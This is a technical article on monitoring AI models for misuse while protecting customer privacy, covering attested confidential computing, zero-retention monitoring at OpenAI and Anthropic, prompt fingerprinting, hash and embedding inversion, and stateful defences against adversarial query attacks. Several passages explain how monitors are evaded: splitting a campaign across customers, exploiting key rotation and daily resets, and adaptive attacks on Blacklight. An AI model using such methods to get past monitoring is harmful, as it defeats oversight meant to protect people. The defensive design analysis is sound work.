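5. If both are in order, the key service sends the decryption key into the TEE. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same order for protecting a model's weights: attestation comes first, and decryption happens only in the protected memory.
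6. The software reads the records and sends out an alert, for example a category and a severity.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. NVIDIA reports that inference with these protections reaches up to 98% of normal performance, though that is a manufacturer's best case.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software, but not that the software is harmless. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of commercial services that offer attested AI, describes one service that started its models from a development version of its system, using a startup script that gave the operator a way to log in remotely. The hardware had measured the script along with everything else, so the attestation could be correct even though the operator had a back door. According to the review, no check on the customer's side could close it.

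Somebody therefore has to read the misuse-detection software. If the provider publishes it, attackers can test inputs against it until they find something it misses. The provider could instead show the code to an outside auditor in confidence, but then every customer has to trust the auditor.

Updates make this harder because any change to the software changes the hash. In Anthropic's tests, engineers could build a new classifier in under an hour. If a hundred banks each take a week to approve it, a widely known jailbreak will keep getting past their monitors during that week. If they approve updates automatically, the inspection in step 1 gives them little assurance about the updated software. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates among the difficulties of such designs, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundary of trust.

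Alerts can also leak information. An alert with 20 categories and five levels of severity can take 100 values, which is far too few to transmit a document but enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bank's employees are discussing a certain merger. Only an inspection of the software can show that it checks for weapons and stolen passwords and nothing else. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* similarly says that users of private AI services in general still have to trust the chip manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

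Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its public descriptions of these monitoring systems that it uses TEEs or attestation. OpenAI is testing both in Private Inference, a separate product meant to hide prompts from the company even while a model is answering. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes the product as running in attested confidential environments, and *迈出"全民隐私智能"第一步*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed in detail how it works. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues for using the same techniques in safety monitoring, but calls this "an open area of exploration".

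OpenAI will probably have to settle the question if Private Inference succeeds. A filter outside the protected environment couldn't read the prompts, so the real-time checks and later analysis would have to run inside such an environment. Until then, customers of PSP and EFS rely on contracts, their control of storage and keys, and what their own audit logs record.

### Confidentiality against correlation

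Some customers cannot rely on a provider's promise that it seldom looks at their data, because rules restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents, plans for an unannounced merger or reports of a drug's side effects. These rules exclude even a trained reviewer at Anthropic. Customers told Anthropic that they saw the value of having a human check the flags, as long as that person worked for them. Anthropic consulted, among others, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

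In Anthropic's announcement, customers praise the result. One says that its logs stay "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". These companies helped to design the system and spoke before its public release, so their praise is better evidence of what they wanted than of how well it works.

The providers reply that some misuse shows up only across several sessions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic cites an operation against about 50 organisations, in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

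This argument supports keeping records more strongly than it supports keeping them at the provider. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports comments made in August by Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research. Gogia said that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time, and that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how much raw content a provider needs besides the signals it keeps. They also disagreed about where to store the material for an investigation. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold that material and the vendor to hold the alert.

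With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for eligible businesses. The provider no longer has to store the text, but it also can't investigate a case from the original conversations, and it may not be able to compare one customer's conversations with another's.

### When customers review their own flags

For some alerts the customer is the best judge. If a bank's agent deletes a folder, the bank can find out whether anyone asked for that, which Anthropic couldn't tell from the transcript alone. The customer also has a strong reason to act on a stolen API key, since it is the victim. Suspected misuse by a single employee is harder to handle. A large bank can give the case to a department that the employee doesn't work in, but in a company of four people the reviewer may be the suspect.

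If the company itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the culprit. The company learns roughly what the provider has noticed and can change its methods. It can also claim that the flagged activity was an authorised security test, as would an honest customer who had been running one.

Under both systems, the provider still receives some signal of its own, checks each request with real-time filters, and can suspend an account without reading anything. How often suspension would be fair depends on the precision of the alerts. If one in ten is right, suspending every flagged customer would cut off nine innocent customers for each guilty one. The provider could ask for evidence first, but then customers would have little choice about sharing the text. A law firm might be unable to clear itself without disclosing its client's secrets, so the appeal OpenAI offers is least useful to some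 of the customers who most need PSP. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given few details on how it would handle false positives.

OpenAI can take a stronger step, which it calls Safety Retention, and withdraw zero retention from a customer. But it must give written notice first, so a customer that has misused the system can stop or move to another company before the first record exists. OpenAI may never have held the text of the earlier misuse.

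A dishonest customer might also interfere with the records. A protected format could make conversations hard to rewrite, but the owner of a storage account can usually delete files or revoke a key. The provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of each record and counting requests, which it must do for billing anyway. If it has billed for 300 requests and the software finds 280 records, 20 are missing, though the count can't show what they contained. Neither company has explained publicly how it checks for missing records.

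Much therefore depends on which customers the providers admit. People are unlikely to develop a weapon at a large bank with regulators on site, but access may extend beyond such customers. Under the temporary zero-retention arrangement that precedes EFS, Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer the same option to their own business customers, and it is working on support for third-party products in EFS too. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary arrangement after misuse, but only if it learns of the misuse.

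Customer review also makes it harder to train the filters on newly found jailbreaks. Under EFS, Anthropic doesn't use customers' data to train models or classifiers, according to Exame. If the password thief's 298th version gets past the filters at a bank, the bank may handle the case properly, but the same version may still work at a hospital the next day. A customer could remove the names and send Anthropic the wording, but that would take extra work.

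Misuse can be spread across customers, such as the hospital and the bank. If the attacker in the campaign of 90 requests alternates between keys stolen from two businesses, neither business's 30-day store ever holds more than 15 of the requests, so software that searches each store separately never raises an alert. A monitor with all the records in one place would raise one on day 20.

The provider can still compare alerts, and if ten customers report the same category in one week, it may suspect a common cause. That helps only when each part of the campaign is large enough to set off its own alert. To catch smaller parts, the software would have to report weaker signals to the provider or send a reduced form of each request to a shared store. Either way, the provider would learn more about customers who have done nothing wrong.

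OpenAI names coordination across accounts as one of the risks that led to PSP, and Anthropic says EFS can detect attacks spread across many sessions and accounts. Those accounts could all belong to one business. Neither company says in its public descriptions whether its software can match a request in one customer's storage with one in another's.

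## Replacing prompts with fingerprints

If the shared store held only fingerprints, a provider could look for matches between customers without collecting their text. Fingerprints that still match after a prompt is reworded can catch more misuse, but they usually also reveal more of the text, which makes it easier for anyone who obtains one to work out the prompt.

### Exact hashes

The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash such as SHA-256, which converts a text into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing even the capitalization produces a different hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the inputs were identical.

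Software normalises the text first, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It typically converts everything to lower case, reduces runs of spaces to one and deletes invisible characters. Too much normalisation gives the same fingerprint to inputs that differ in meaning. In many programming languages, for example, capitalisation affects what a program does.

The provider also has to choose which text to hash. Many applications send the model the whole conversation with every new message, so a hash of the full request changes at each turn even if the user repeats the same question. Hashing the newest user message separately avoids this.

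Exact hashes are good at finding copies. If a jailbreak circulates on a forum and a thousand people paste it unchanged, their messages all have the same hash.

A keyed hash adds a secret key to the calculation. The standard method is HMAC, which computes H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ text)), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, K₁ and K₂ are two values that the software derives from the key, and ‖ means joining end to end. A keyed hash matches the same inputs as an ordinary hash as long as the key stays the same, but only someone with access to the key can compute it.

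### MinHash for near-duplicates

Software can recognise a rewording by breaking each prompt into overlapping word sequences, called shingles, and measuring how many two prompts share. Suppose the thief first writes "write a program that copies saved passwords from the browser and sends them to me". These 15 words contain 13 three-word sequences, starting with "write a program" and "a program that". The thief then changes "copies" to "collects". Three of the sequences contained "copies", so the new prompt shares the other ten with the first and has three new ones.

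Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number that occur in either prompt:

J(A,B) = |A∩B| / |A∪B| = 10/16 = 0.625

Calculating the similarity between two prompts directly requires both sets of sequences, which amounts to keeping the text. MinHash instead estimates the similarity from numbers, by hashing every sequence in a prompt and keeping only the smallest result.

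This works because hash values behave like random numbers, so each of the 16 sequences in the example is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two prompts have the same minimum if that sequence is one of the ten they share, and different minima if it is one of the six that appear in only one prompt. The minima therefore agree with probability 10/16, which equals J. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) gives the same argument for a variant that counts repeated words separately, so that a word typed 50 times weighs more than a word typed once.

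Comparing two prompts' minima under one hash function gives only a yes or a no. With k different hash functions, the share of minima that agree estimates the similarity J with a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k). With 128 functions, a prompt's signature is its list of 128 minima, and the standard error at a similarity of 0.625 is about 0.04.

Many applications put the same long instructions in front of every user's question, which can inflate the measured similarity between requests. If two requests share 2,000 sequences from those instructions and each have 20 of their own, their similarity is 2,000/2,040, or 98%, whatever the users asked. The software should remove the instructions before computing the signature.

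### Banding

A provider with 100 million stored signatures can't compare each new one with all of them. Banding narrows the search by cutting each signature into b bands of r numbers and comparing two prompts further only if their signatures match on every number in at least one band.

*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes how its developers cleaned the training text for an energy-industry model, derives the chance of a match step by step. If two prompts have similarity s, all r numbers in one band agree with probability sʳ. The band therefore fails to match with probability 1−sʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1−sʳ)ᵇ. The probability of at least one match is

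P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

The next table gives the formula's results for 16 bands of eight numbers, which use all 128, and for 16 bands of four, which use only 64.

| Similarity of the two prompts | Match with 16 bands of 8 | Match with 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 99.98% |
| 0.625 (the thief's one-word change) | 31% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 12% |

A small edit is more likely to prevent a match when the prompt is short. Changing one word cuts the similarity of the 15-word prompt to 0.625, and the wider bands then usually miss it. The same change in a 200-word prompt leaves the similarity at 0.97, where a match is practically certain. A long series of rewordings is easier to catch than a single pair because each new version can match any earlier one. The comparisons are not quite independent, but if they were, a new version with similarity 0.625 to each of ten earlier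 ones would have about a 98% chance of matching at least one.

Bands of four catch more rewordings but produce many more accidental matches. If a store holds 10,000 prompts that resemble a new one only because they share a template, at a similarity of 0.3, the narrow bands return about 1,200 of them and the wide bands about ten. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses the narrow layout and then removes the accidental matches by calculating the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. It treats a pair as duplicates only at 0.80 or above, and this removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 documents. (The match rates it prints, 98.4% at a similarity of 0.8 and 63.2% at 0.5, are slightly lower than its own formula gives.)

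A monitor that has deleted the text can't make this exact check, but it can estimate the similarity if it has kept the full signatures. At eight bytes per number, a signature takes 1,024 bytes. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) saves memory by hashing the numbers in each band into a single 64-bit number, which would reduce the record to 128 bytes. The monitor could then still check which bands match, but could no longer estimate the similarity well.

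*LSHBloom* (2024) puts each band's number into a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that shows whether a value has probably occurred before. This is enough for discarding duplicates, but monitoring for misuse also requires knowing which account sent the earlier prompt, which a Bloom filter doesn't record. A provider also can't delete single entries from an ordinary Bloom filter, so it would need to start a new set of filters each day and delete the oldest set when its retention window ended.

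### SimHash, embeddings and image hashes

SimHash compresses a text into a short value, often 64 bits. It first hashes each word or sequence to 64 bits. For each of the 64 positions, it adds one for every hash with a 1 there and subtracts one for every hash with a 0, then records a 1 if the total is positive and a 0 otherwise. Texts that share most of their words produce mostly the same bits. If two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a measure of how closely their word counts agree, their values differ in about nine of the 64 bits. SimHash needs much less space than MinHash, but with only 64 bits, the number that differ can vary a lot by chance, particularly for short prompts.

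Both methods compare wording, not meaning. The thief could replace the first prompt with "I need code to grab stored login details out of Chrome, then email me everything". The thief would still be asking for nearly the same thing, but the two prompts have only the words "to" and "me" in common. They share no three-word sequence, so their Jaccard similarity is zero and MinHash will not match them.

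Comparing embeddings may catch this pair. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The monitor looks for earlier prompts whose embeddings are close to the new one's. But "how do I stop a program from copying the passwords saved in my browser?" is probably also close to both of the thief's prompts, so an embedding match is weaker evidence of repeated probing than a MinHash match.

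Embeddings also take more space. A list of 1,536 numbers at four bytes each occupies 6,144 bytes, or 48 times as much as the 16 band numbers. At 100 million prompts a day, that adds up to 614 gigabytes daily instead of 13. Embeddings from different models also can't be compared, so a provider that changes models has to recompute the old embeddings from the text. If the text is gone, the provider can no longer match them.

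Perceptual hashes do for images roughly what SimHash does for text. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ give similar hashes to an image and a resized or recompressed copy of it. PDQ produces 256-bit hashes, and Meta suggests treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 bits. Perceptual hashes are mainly used to find copies of known child abuse images. In monitoring a language model for misuse, they could also find repeated uploads of a screenshot of a blocked prompt, but not the same words in another font. Blacklight, which detects repeated probing of image classifiers, instead computes exact hashes of many small pieces of each image.

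### Guessing the prompt from its hash

Nobody can reverse a SHA-256 hash, but a thief who steals a store of ordinary hashes can hash a list of likely prompts and look for matches. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), from the board of the EU's data protection authorities, describe the same attack on SHA-256 hashes of names. One fast graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so it can test a trillion candidates in 100 seconds.

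A trillion guesses are far too few to cover all possible prompts, since fifteen words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁶⁰ combinations. But people don't choose words at random, and the guesser usually has some idea of what to look for. A trillion guesses are enough to try a million wordings of "should we buy this company?" with each of a million company names. Sometimes the guesser already has the text. An employer with a copy of a leaked memo could hash its paragraphs to find out whether somebody pasted one into a chatbot, and from which account.

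A full MinHash signature is easier to reverse than an ordinary hash if the hash functions are public. Each of its 128 numbers is the hash of one three-word sequence from the prompt, and 10,000 common words form a trillion such sequences. A guesser can try all of them against all 128 functions in about three and a half hours. The signature of a 15-word prompt almost certainly covers all 13 of its sequences, and their overlaps reveal the order. A rare surname leaves a gap, but the guesser knows the words around it and has only the name left to guess.

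Hashing each band into one number blocks this shortcut, since a guess has to produce eight correct minima at once. But a guess with a similarity of 0.8 to the real prompt still matches on at least one band 95% of the time, so a guesser who gets most of the wording right usually receives confirmation and can refine the rest. SHA-256 doesn't provide this feedback, because a guess that is wrong by one letter fails to match, just as a random string would.

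### What salts, keys and expiry dates fix

A salt is a value that the software adds to the text before hashing. With a different random salt for every record, the guesser can't hash the list once and compare it with the whole store. A trillion guesses then take 100 seconds per record, or more than three years for a million records. But the same prompt gets a different hash each time, so the monitor can't match repeats unless it hashes every new prompt with every stored salt. Using one salt for the whole store preserves matching, but unless that salt is secret, it only protects against lists of hashes that someone computed in advance.

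*Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that hashing can leave a high risk of identifying the original message. Its recommendations include using a confidential key or a salt, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. A monitor that has to recognise repeats must use the same secret for every record, which in practice means a key.

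If the key is a random 256-bit value, someone who steals the store can't use it to guess prompts without also getting the key. The key protects MinHash too, if the software computes an HMAC of each word sequence and takes the minima of those values. The EDPB notes that the secret must be hard to guess, so the date on which the software ran would be a poor key.

A key does not protect against people who can use it. An employee who can submit text for hashing and read the store can still test guesses. The EDPB recommends keeping keys in dedicated hardware, limiting how often anyone can call the hashing service, and logging each use. At ten calls a second, a trillion guesses would take over 3,000 years, but a thousand guesses based on a leaked memo would take only 100 seconds. An intruder with continuing access to the store might not need to call the hashing service directly. They could send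 a guess to the model from an ordinary account and look for older fingerprints that match the new one.

The EDPB also suggests hash functions designed for passwords, such as Argon2, which are deliberately slow. If one hash takes a tenth of a second, a provider needs about 116 processor cores to hash 100 million prompts a day, while a trillion guesses would take a single core over 3,000 years. A large provider could handle this for exact hashes, but MinHash would require much more computation because a long prompt contains thousands of word sequences, each of which needs its own slow hash.

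Key rotation limits the damage if a key leaks. If the provider creates a new key every 30 days and destroys the old one, nobody, including the provider, can test guesses against the older fingerprints. The monitor can't match a new prompt with an old one either. The EDPB describes changing pseudonyms daily as a way to prevent linking. An organisation that does this can connect a person's records from Monday with each other but not with those from Tuesday.

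In the campaign of 90 requests, one a day, weekly rotation would hide the pattern as completely as a seven-day log does. With a 30-day key, the timing of the alert depends on when the campaign begins. If it begins on a key's first day, the alert comes on day 20 of the campaign. If it begins on the key's sixteenth day, the first 15 requests fall under the old key and the count then restarts, so the alert comes on day 35.

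Overlapping keys fix this. The provider introduces a new key every 30 days, uses each for 60, and stores every fingerprint under both active keys. Any two requests up to 30 days apart then share a key, and the alert comes on day 20 whatever the starting date. The provider has to store twice as many fingerprints and protect each key for twice as long.

The provider can replace a weak key without losing its existing fingerprints by applying a second keyed hash to them. The EDPB recommends this method because it doesn't require the original data. New prompts must then go through both hashes so they can be matched against the old records. Anyone with both keys can still test guesses against those records.

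Keeping fingerprints for only a short time reduces how many a thief finds and how far back a court order can reach, as long as the provider also deletes its backups. It doesn't make it harder to guess the prompt behind a fingerprint, and it hinders monitoring just as much as deleting text does.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Besides guessing the text behind an embedding, an attacker can train a neural network to turn the embedding back into text. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, traces this research to a 2023 attack called GEIA, which trained a model to rebuild a sentence one token at a time. A later method, vec2text, makes a first guess and then corrects it. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which reproduces the original vec2text study, explains that a trained model makes each correction using the target embedding, the embedding of the current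 guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. The method then computes the embedding of the corrected text and repeats the process.

The original study recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly in its best setting. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial embeddings, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. It recovered 31.6% of the health prompts from the embeddings of Mistral's model.

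Many of the health prompts may follow a stock form such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a model can complete with little help, so the high figure for them doesn't mean that medical text is especially exposed. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often their system would guess right without the embedding, so part of the 47.4% may come from the predictability of the prompts. But they allowed only five rounds of correction and didn't search among several alternatives at each round, so a more patient attacker might recover more. A reconstruction with one wrong preposition can still be harmful if it gets the disease right, and they didn't measure how often the system recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

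Training the system for the OpenAI embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. An attacker could probably rent that much computing time for a few hundred dollars. Once trained, the system works on every embedding from that model. The attacker also needs to compute new embeddings with the same model, which is easy if the provider uses a commercial one and harder if it keeps its own model private.

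Embeddings are difficult to protect because the distances that make them useful for matching also guide an attacker's corrections. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* considers adding noise, but enough noise to stop the attacker also blurs the distances between genuine matches. A provider could scramble all its embeddings with one secret rotation, which leaves distances unchanged. But anyone who knows the prompts behind 1,536 of the scrambled embeddings can generally calculate the rotation. A provider should therefore treat stored embeddings much like the prompts themselves, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention periods that suit the original text. Storing the internal values a language model computes for each token is no safer, because work cited in *ctELM* recovered text from those too.

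### Whether fingerprints are personal data

European regulators generally class data like these fingerprints as pseudonymised, meaning that linking them to a person takes extra information such as a key. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are still personal data, even when another party keeps the extra information. Destroying the old key in a rotation doesn't automatically change this, because a record with an unreadable fingerprint may still show that account 7f3a sent something at 14:02 and that the filter blocked it.

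The EU's Court of Justice has since made the answer depend more on who holds the data. In EDPS v SRB, it ruled that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for everyone, as Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* reports. The same file can be personal for a hospital that has the key and anonymous for a researcher with no realistic way to identify the patients. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, apply the ruling. They define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes different treatment possible, even without a name.

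Because a misuse monitor exists to treat some accounts differently from others, the fingerprints from an individual's account are almost certainly personal data for the provider. Even when the account belongs to an organization such as a bank, a code for one of its employees points to a person.

A match in a shared store helps only if somebody can trace it to an account. The draft treats data as personal even for a holder who can't identify anyone, if that holder is likely to pass the data to somebody who can. If the store's operator reports matches to the bank, and the bank looks up the employee, the store probably contains personal data from the start, even if it has no account codes.

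None of this prohibits fingerprints. The EDPB says pseudonymisation can make it easier to rely on legitimate interest, the likely legal basis for a misuse monitor. But the provider still needs a purpose and a deletion date for the fingerprints, as it does for text, and shouldn't call them "anonymous" while people can still be identified.

The rules may still change. The board's guidelines on pseudonymisation date from January 2025, before the court's ruling, and the board was still working on them in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *When Is Personal Not Personal?*. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the holder-dependent test into the GDPR itself, but according to Mondaq, the member states' compromise text reportedly dropped the change.

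The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive claims by companies, warned in July 2024 that hashes "aren't 'anonymous'". It noted that its former chief technologist had shown in 2012 how to reverse the hash of a Social Security number by trying every possible number, and said computers could now do this in seconds. The FTC had already brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers by hashed identifiers from their phones. In another case, it alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp gave Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would match them to Facebook users.

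The FTC's warning is about identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, and the agency acknowledges that hashing has valid uses in security. Prompts vary much more than phone numbers, so the warning applies less directly to hashes of whole prompts. But it applies fully to the hashed user ID next to the fingerprint, and to any promise that nobody can be identified from a log of hashes.

### What providers have published

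No large AI provider appears to have said publicly that it monitors text prompts for misuse by comparing hashes. Google comes closest with the "anonymized shingles" in its policy for one frontier model. That term could mean either readable runs of words or hashes made with a secret key. Anyone with a full set of readable runs could piece much of the text together from the overlaps, while keyed hashes would be far safer.

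OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they compare uploaded images with hashes of known child abuse material. According to its documentation, OpenAI also hashes the opening of a prompt to send similar requests to the same machine, which saves computation. Hashing prompts on a large scale is therefore clearly feasible, but there is no public evidence of how well it would catch misuse in text.

| Fingerprint | What it matches | What it leaks | Cost |
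|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Identical text after normalisation | Whether a guessed text is in the store, to anyone | 32 bytes; very little computation |
| HMAC | Identical text under the same key | The same, but only to someone who can use the key | 32 bytes, plus safe storage and rotation of the key |
| MinHash, full signature | Texts that share many word sequences | The word sequences themselves, unless the hashes are keyed | 1,024 bytes for 128 numbers |
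| MinHash, band numbers only | The same, without a good estimate of similarity | Whether a guess is close, unless the hashes are keyed | 128 bytes for 16 bands |
| SimHash | Texts with mostly the same words | Whether a guess is close, unless the hashes are keyed | 8 bytes; more chance matches for short texts |
| Embedding | Texts with similar meanings, including many paraphrases | Often the gist, sometimes the exact text | About 6,000 bytes, plus running a neural network on each prompt |
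| Perceptual image hash | Resized or slightly altered copies of a picture | Whether a known picture is in the store | 32 bytes for PDQ, 144 for PhotoDNA |

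## Matching fingerprints to catch repeated probing

Fingerprint matching for detecting misuse comes from research on image classifiers, programs that give each picture a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". An attacker might want a picture that people still recognise as a stop sign but that the classifier labels as a speed limit. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find one by trial and error, sending a picture, reading the label, changing some pixels slightly and trying again. The search can take from several hundred to several hundred thousand nearly identical pictures, so a defender who keeps a record of past pictures can notice the search before it succeeds.

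### One store per account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the first defence against this kind of search that Chen, Carlini and Wagner knew of. It stores each account's recent pictures as lists of 256 numbers. A small neural network, called an encoder, computes these lists so that a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies get similar ones. When a new picture arrives, the software finds the 50 most similar earlier pictures from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider bans the account.

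In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photos, two attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. Since the attacker loses an account with each detection, producing a single adversarial example would take hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Both figures equal one detection for every 51 pictures. The software can't check an account until it has stored 50 pictures, and it empties the store after each detection, so it caught these attacks about as often as its design allows.

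Storing the fingerprints costs little. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 pictures a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month to keep.

False alarms could do more harm. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of harmless pictures would trigger an alarm. At that rate, an honest customer who sends 1,000 pictures could easily lose their account, and the researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

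*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tests the same detector against a form of theft. The attacker surrounds images of skin lesions with a designed frame that makes someone else's classifier, built for everyday objects, sort the lesions instead. Designing the frame takes tens of thousands of similar queries. In one test, the detector raised 980 alarms over 51,480 queries, 97% of the most it could have raised.

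But when the attacker first designed the frame on a different classifier and used the target only for final adjustments, the number of alarms fell to 78, and the attacker's accuracy stayed almost the same. Zheng and colleagues report this as 85% of the possible detections and still consider the defence effective, but that percentage doesn't show that the attacker now needs less than a tenth as many accounts.

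### Blacklight, step by step

A defence based on bans works only if new accounts are hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can always get more. Their system therefore compares each picture with those from all accounts and rejects suspicious pictures without banning anyone. It works like this:

1. Round each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, to a multiple of 50.
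2. Write the values in one long row and cut it into overlapping windows of 20. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 windows.
3. Add a secret salt to each window and hash it. The salt stays the same until the next reset, so it does the job of a key.
4. Sort the hashes by value and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Look up each of the 50 in a table of earlier hashes, and count how many the new picture shares with each earlier one.
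6. If any earlier picture shares more than 25, reject the new one.
7. Empty the store regularly, for example once a day, and choose a new salt.

Li and colleagues suggest hashing with SHA-3. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) gives SHA-256 as an example for this kind of system, and either would work.

The rounding in step 1 makes the fingerprint tolerate small changes. Suppose an attack makes every pixel one level brighter. Without rounding, every window changes and no hashes match. With rounding, only about one rounded value in 50 changes, so a window of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. About 33 of the 50 hashes still match, and the system rejects the picture.

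A toy version works on pictures with eight pixel values. It hashes windows of three values, keeps the three highest hashes and rejects a picture that shares more than one of them with an earlier picture. The hashes in this example are invented two-digit numbers.

| Step | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 60, 130, 210, 95, 40, 180, 30 | 14, 63, 127, 208, 97, 44, 183, 61 |
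| Divided by 50, rounded down | 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3, 1 |
| Windows | 012, 124, 241, 410, 103, 030 | 012, 124, 241, 410, 103, 031 |
| Hashes | 37, 91, 08, 64, 72, 55 | 37, 91, 08, 64, 72, 80 |
| Fingerprint | 91, 72, 64 | 91, 80, 72 |

All eight pixel values differ between the two pictures, but only the last still differs after rounding. It changes the hash of one window to 80, which pushes 64 out of the fingerprint. The two fingerprints still share 91 and 72, so the system rejects the second picture.

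### How well Blacklight worked

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photos and larger photos. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. For four of the five, it needed between two and seven queries on average and flagged at least 95% of the attack's queries. The fifth, the Boundary attack, starts from a different picture and approaches the target slowly. Blacklight took 19 to 48 queries to detect it and flagged 62% to 95% of its queries.

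When the system rejected everything it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is partly due to the query limit, since in seven of the 20 combinations of attack and classifier, fewer than half of the attacks would have succeeded within it even without a defence.

The false positive rate was below 0.1%. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 raised it to 0.74% on the small photos. But Li and colleagues measured these rates on standard collections in which nearly every photo shows something different. A customer who submits frames from a security camera would legitimately send thousands of near-copies a day.

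Fifty 32-byte hashes take up 1,600 bytes per picture, or 1.6 gigabytes for a million pictures. The paper gives 160 bytes per picture, which doesn't match its own total of two gigabytes per million. Comparing a new picture with 100,000 earlier ones took a few milliseconds on a desktop computer.

Li and colleagues also tested the detector by Chen and colleagues and found that it flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries. They attribute this to the amount of computation its comparisons require, which leads it to clear its stored pictures after each detection. But a detector that needs 50 stored pictures before each alarm can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%, however fast it runs. That is enough if the attacker loses an account with every alarm and accounts are hard to replace. If accounts are free, the attacker can open another and continue. In this test, between 78% and 100% of attacks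 succeeded.

A patient attacker can exploit the daily reset. In a simulation, an attacker who knew the schedule stopped at each rejection and continued after the next reset. The fastest of these attacks took 1,092 days.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) designed attacks that adapt to such defences and raised the success rate against Blacklight and three similar systems to almost 100%.

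### Choosing a store and a response

Feng and colleagues describe all four systems in the same terms, so their designs are easy to compare. PIHA blurs an image, changes its colour representation and computes a perceptual hash from the texture of each block. IIoT-SDA, which protects malware detectors on industrial devices, arranges a program's code into a grid so that an encoder can process it much like an image.

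| System | Store | Basis of comparison | Earlier inputs used for the score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One per account | Learned encoding | The 50 nearest | Ban the account |
| Blacklight | Shared | Exact hashes of small windows | The nearest | Reject the query |
| PIHA | Shared | Perceptual hash | The nearest | Reject the query |
| IIoT-SDA | One per account | Learned encoding | The 11 nearest | Reject the query |

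Keeping a separate fingerprint store for each account makes an attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off* mentions SEAT, a similar defence against model copying, which forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts per stolen model. That might deter someone with one credit card, but it would hardly have deterred the operators of the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to the copying of its models.

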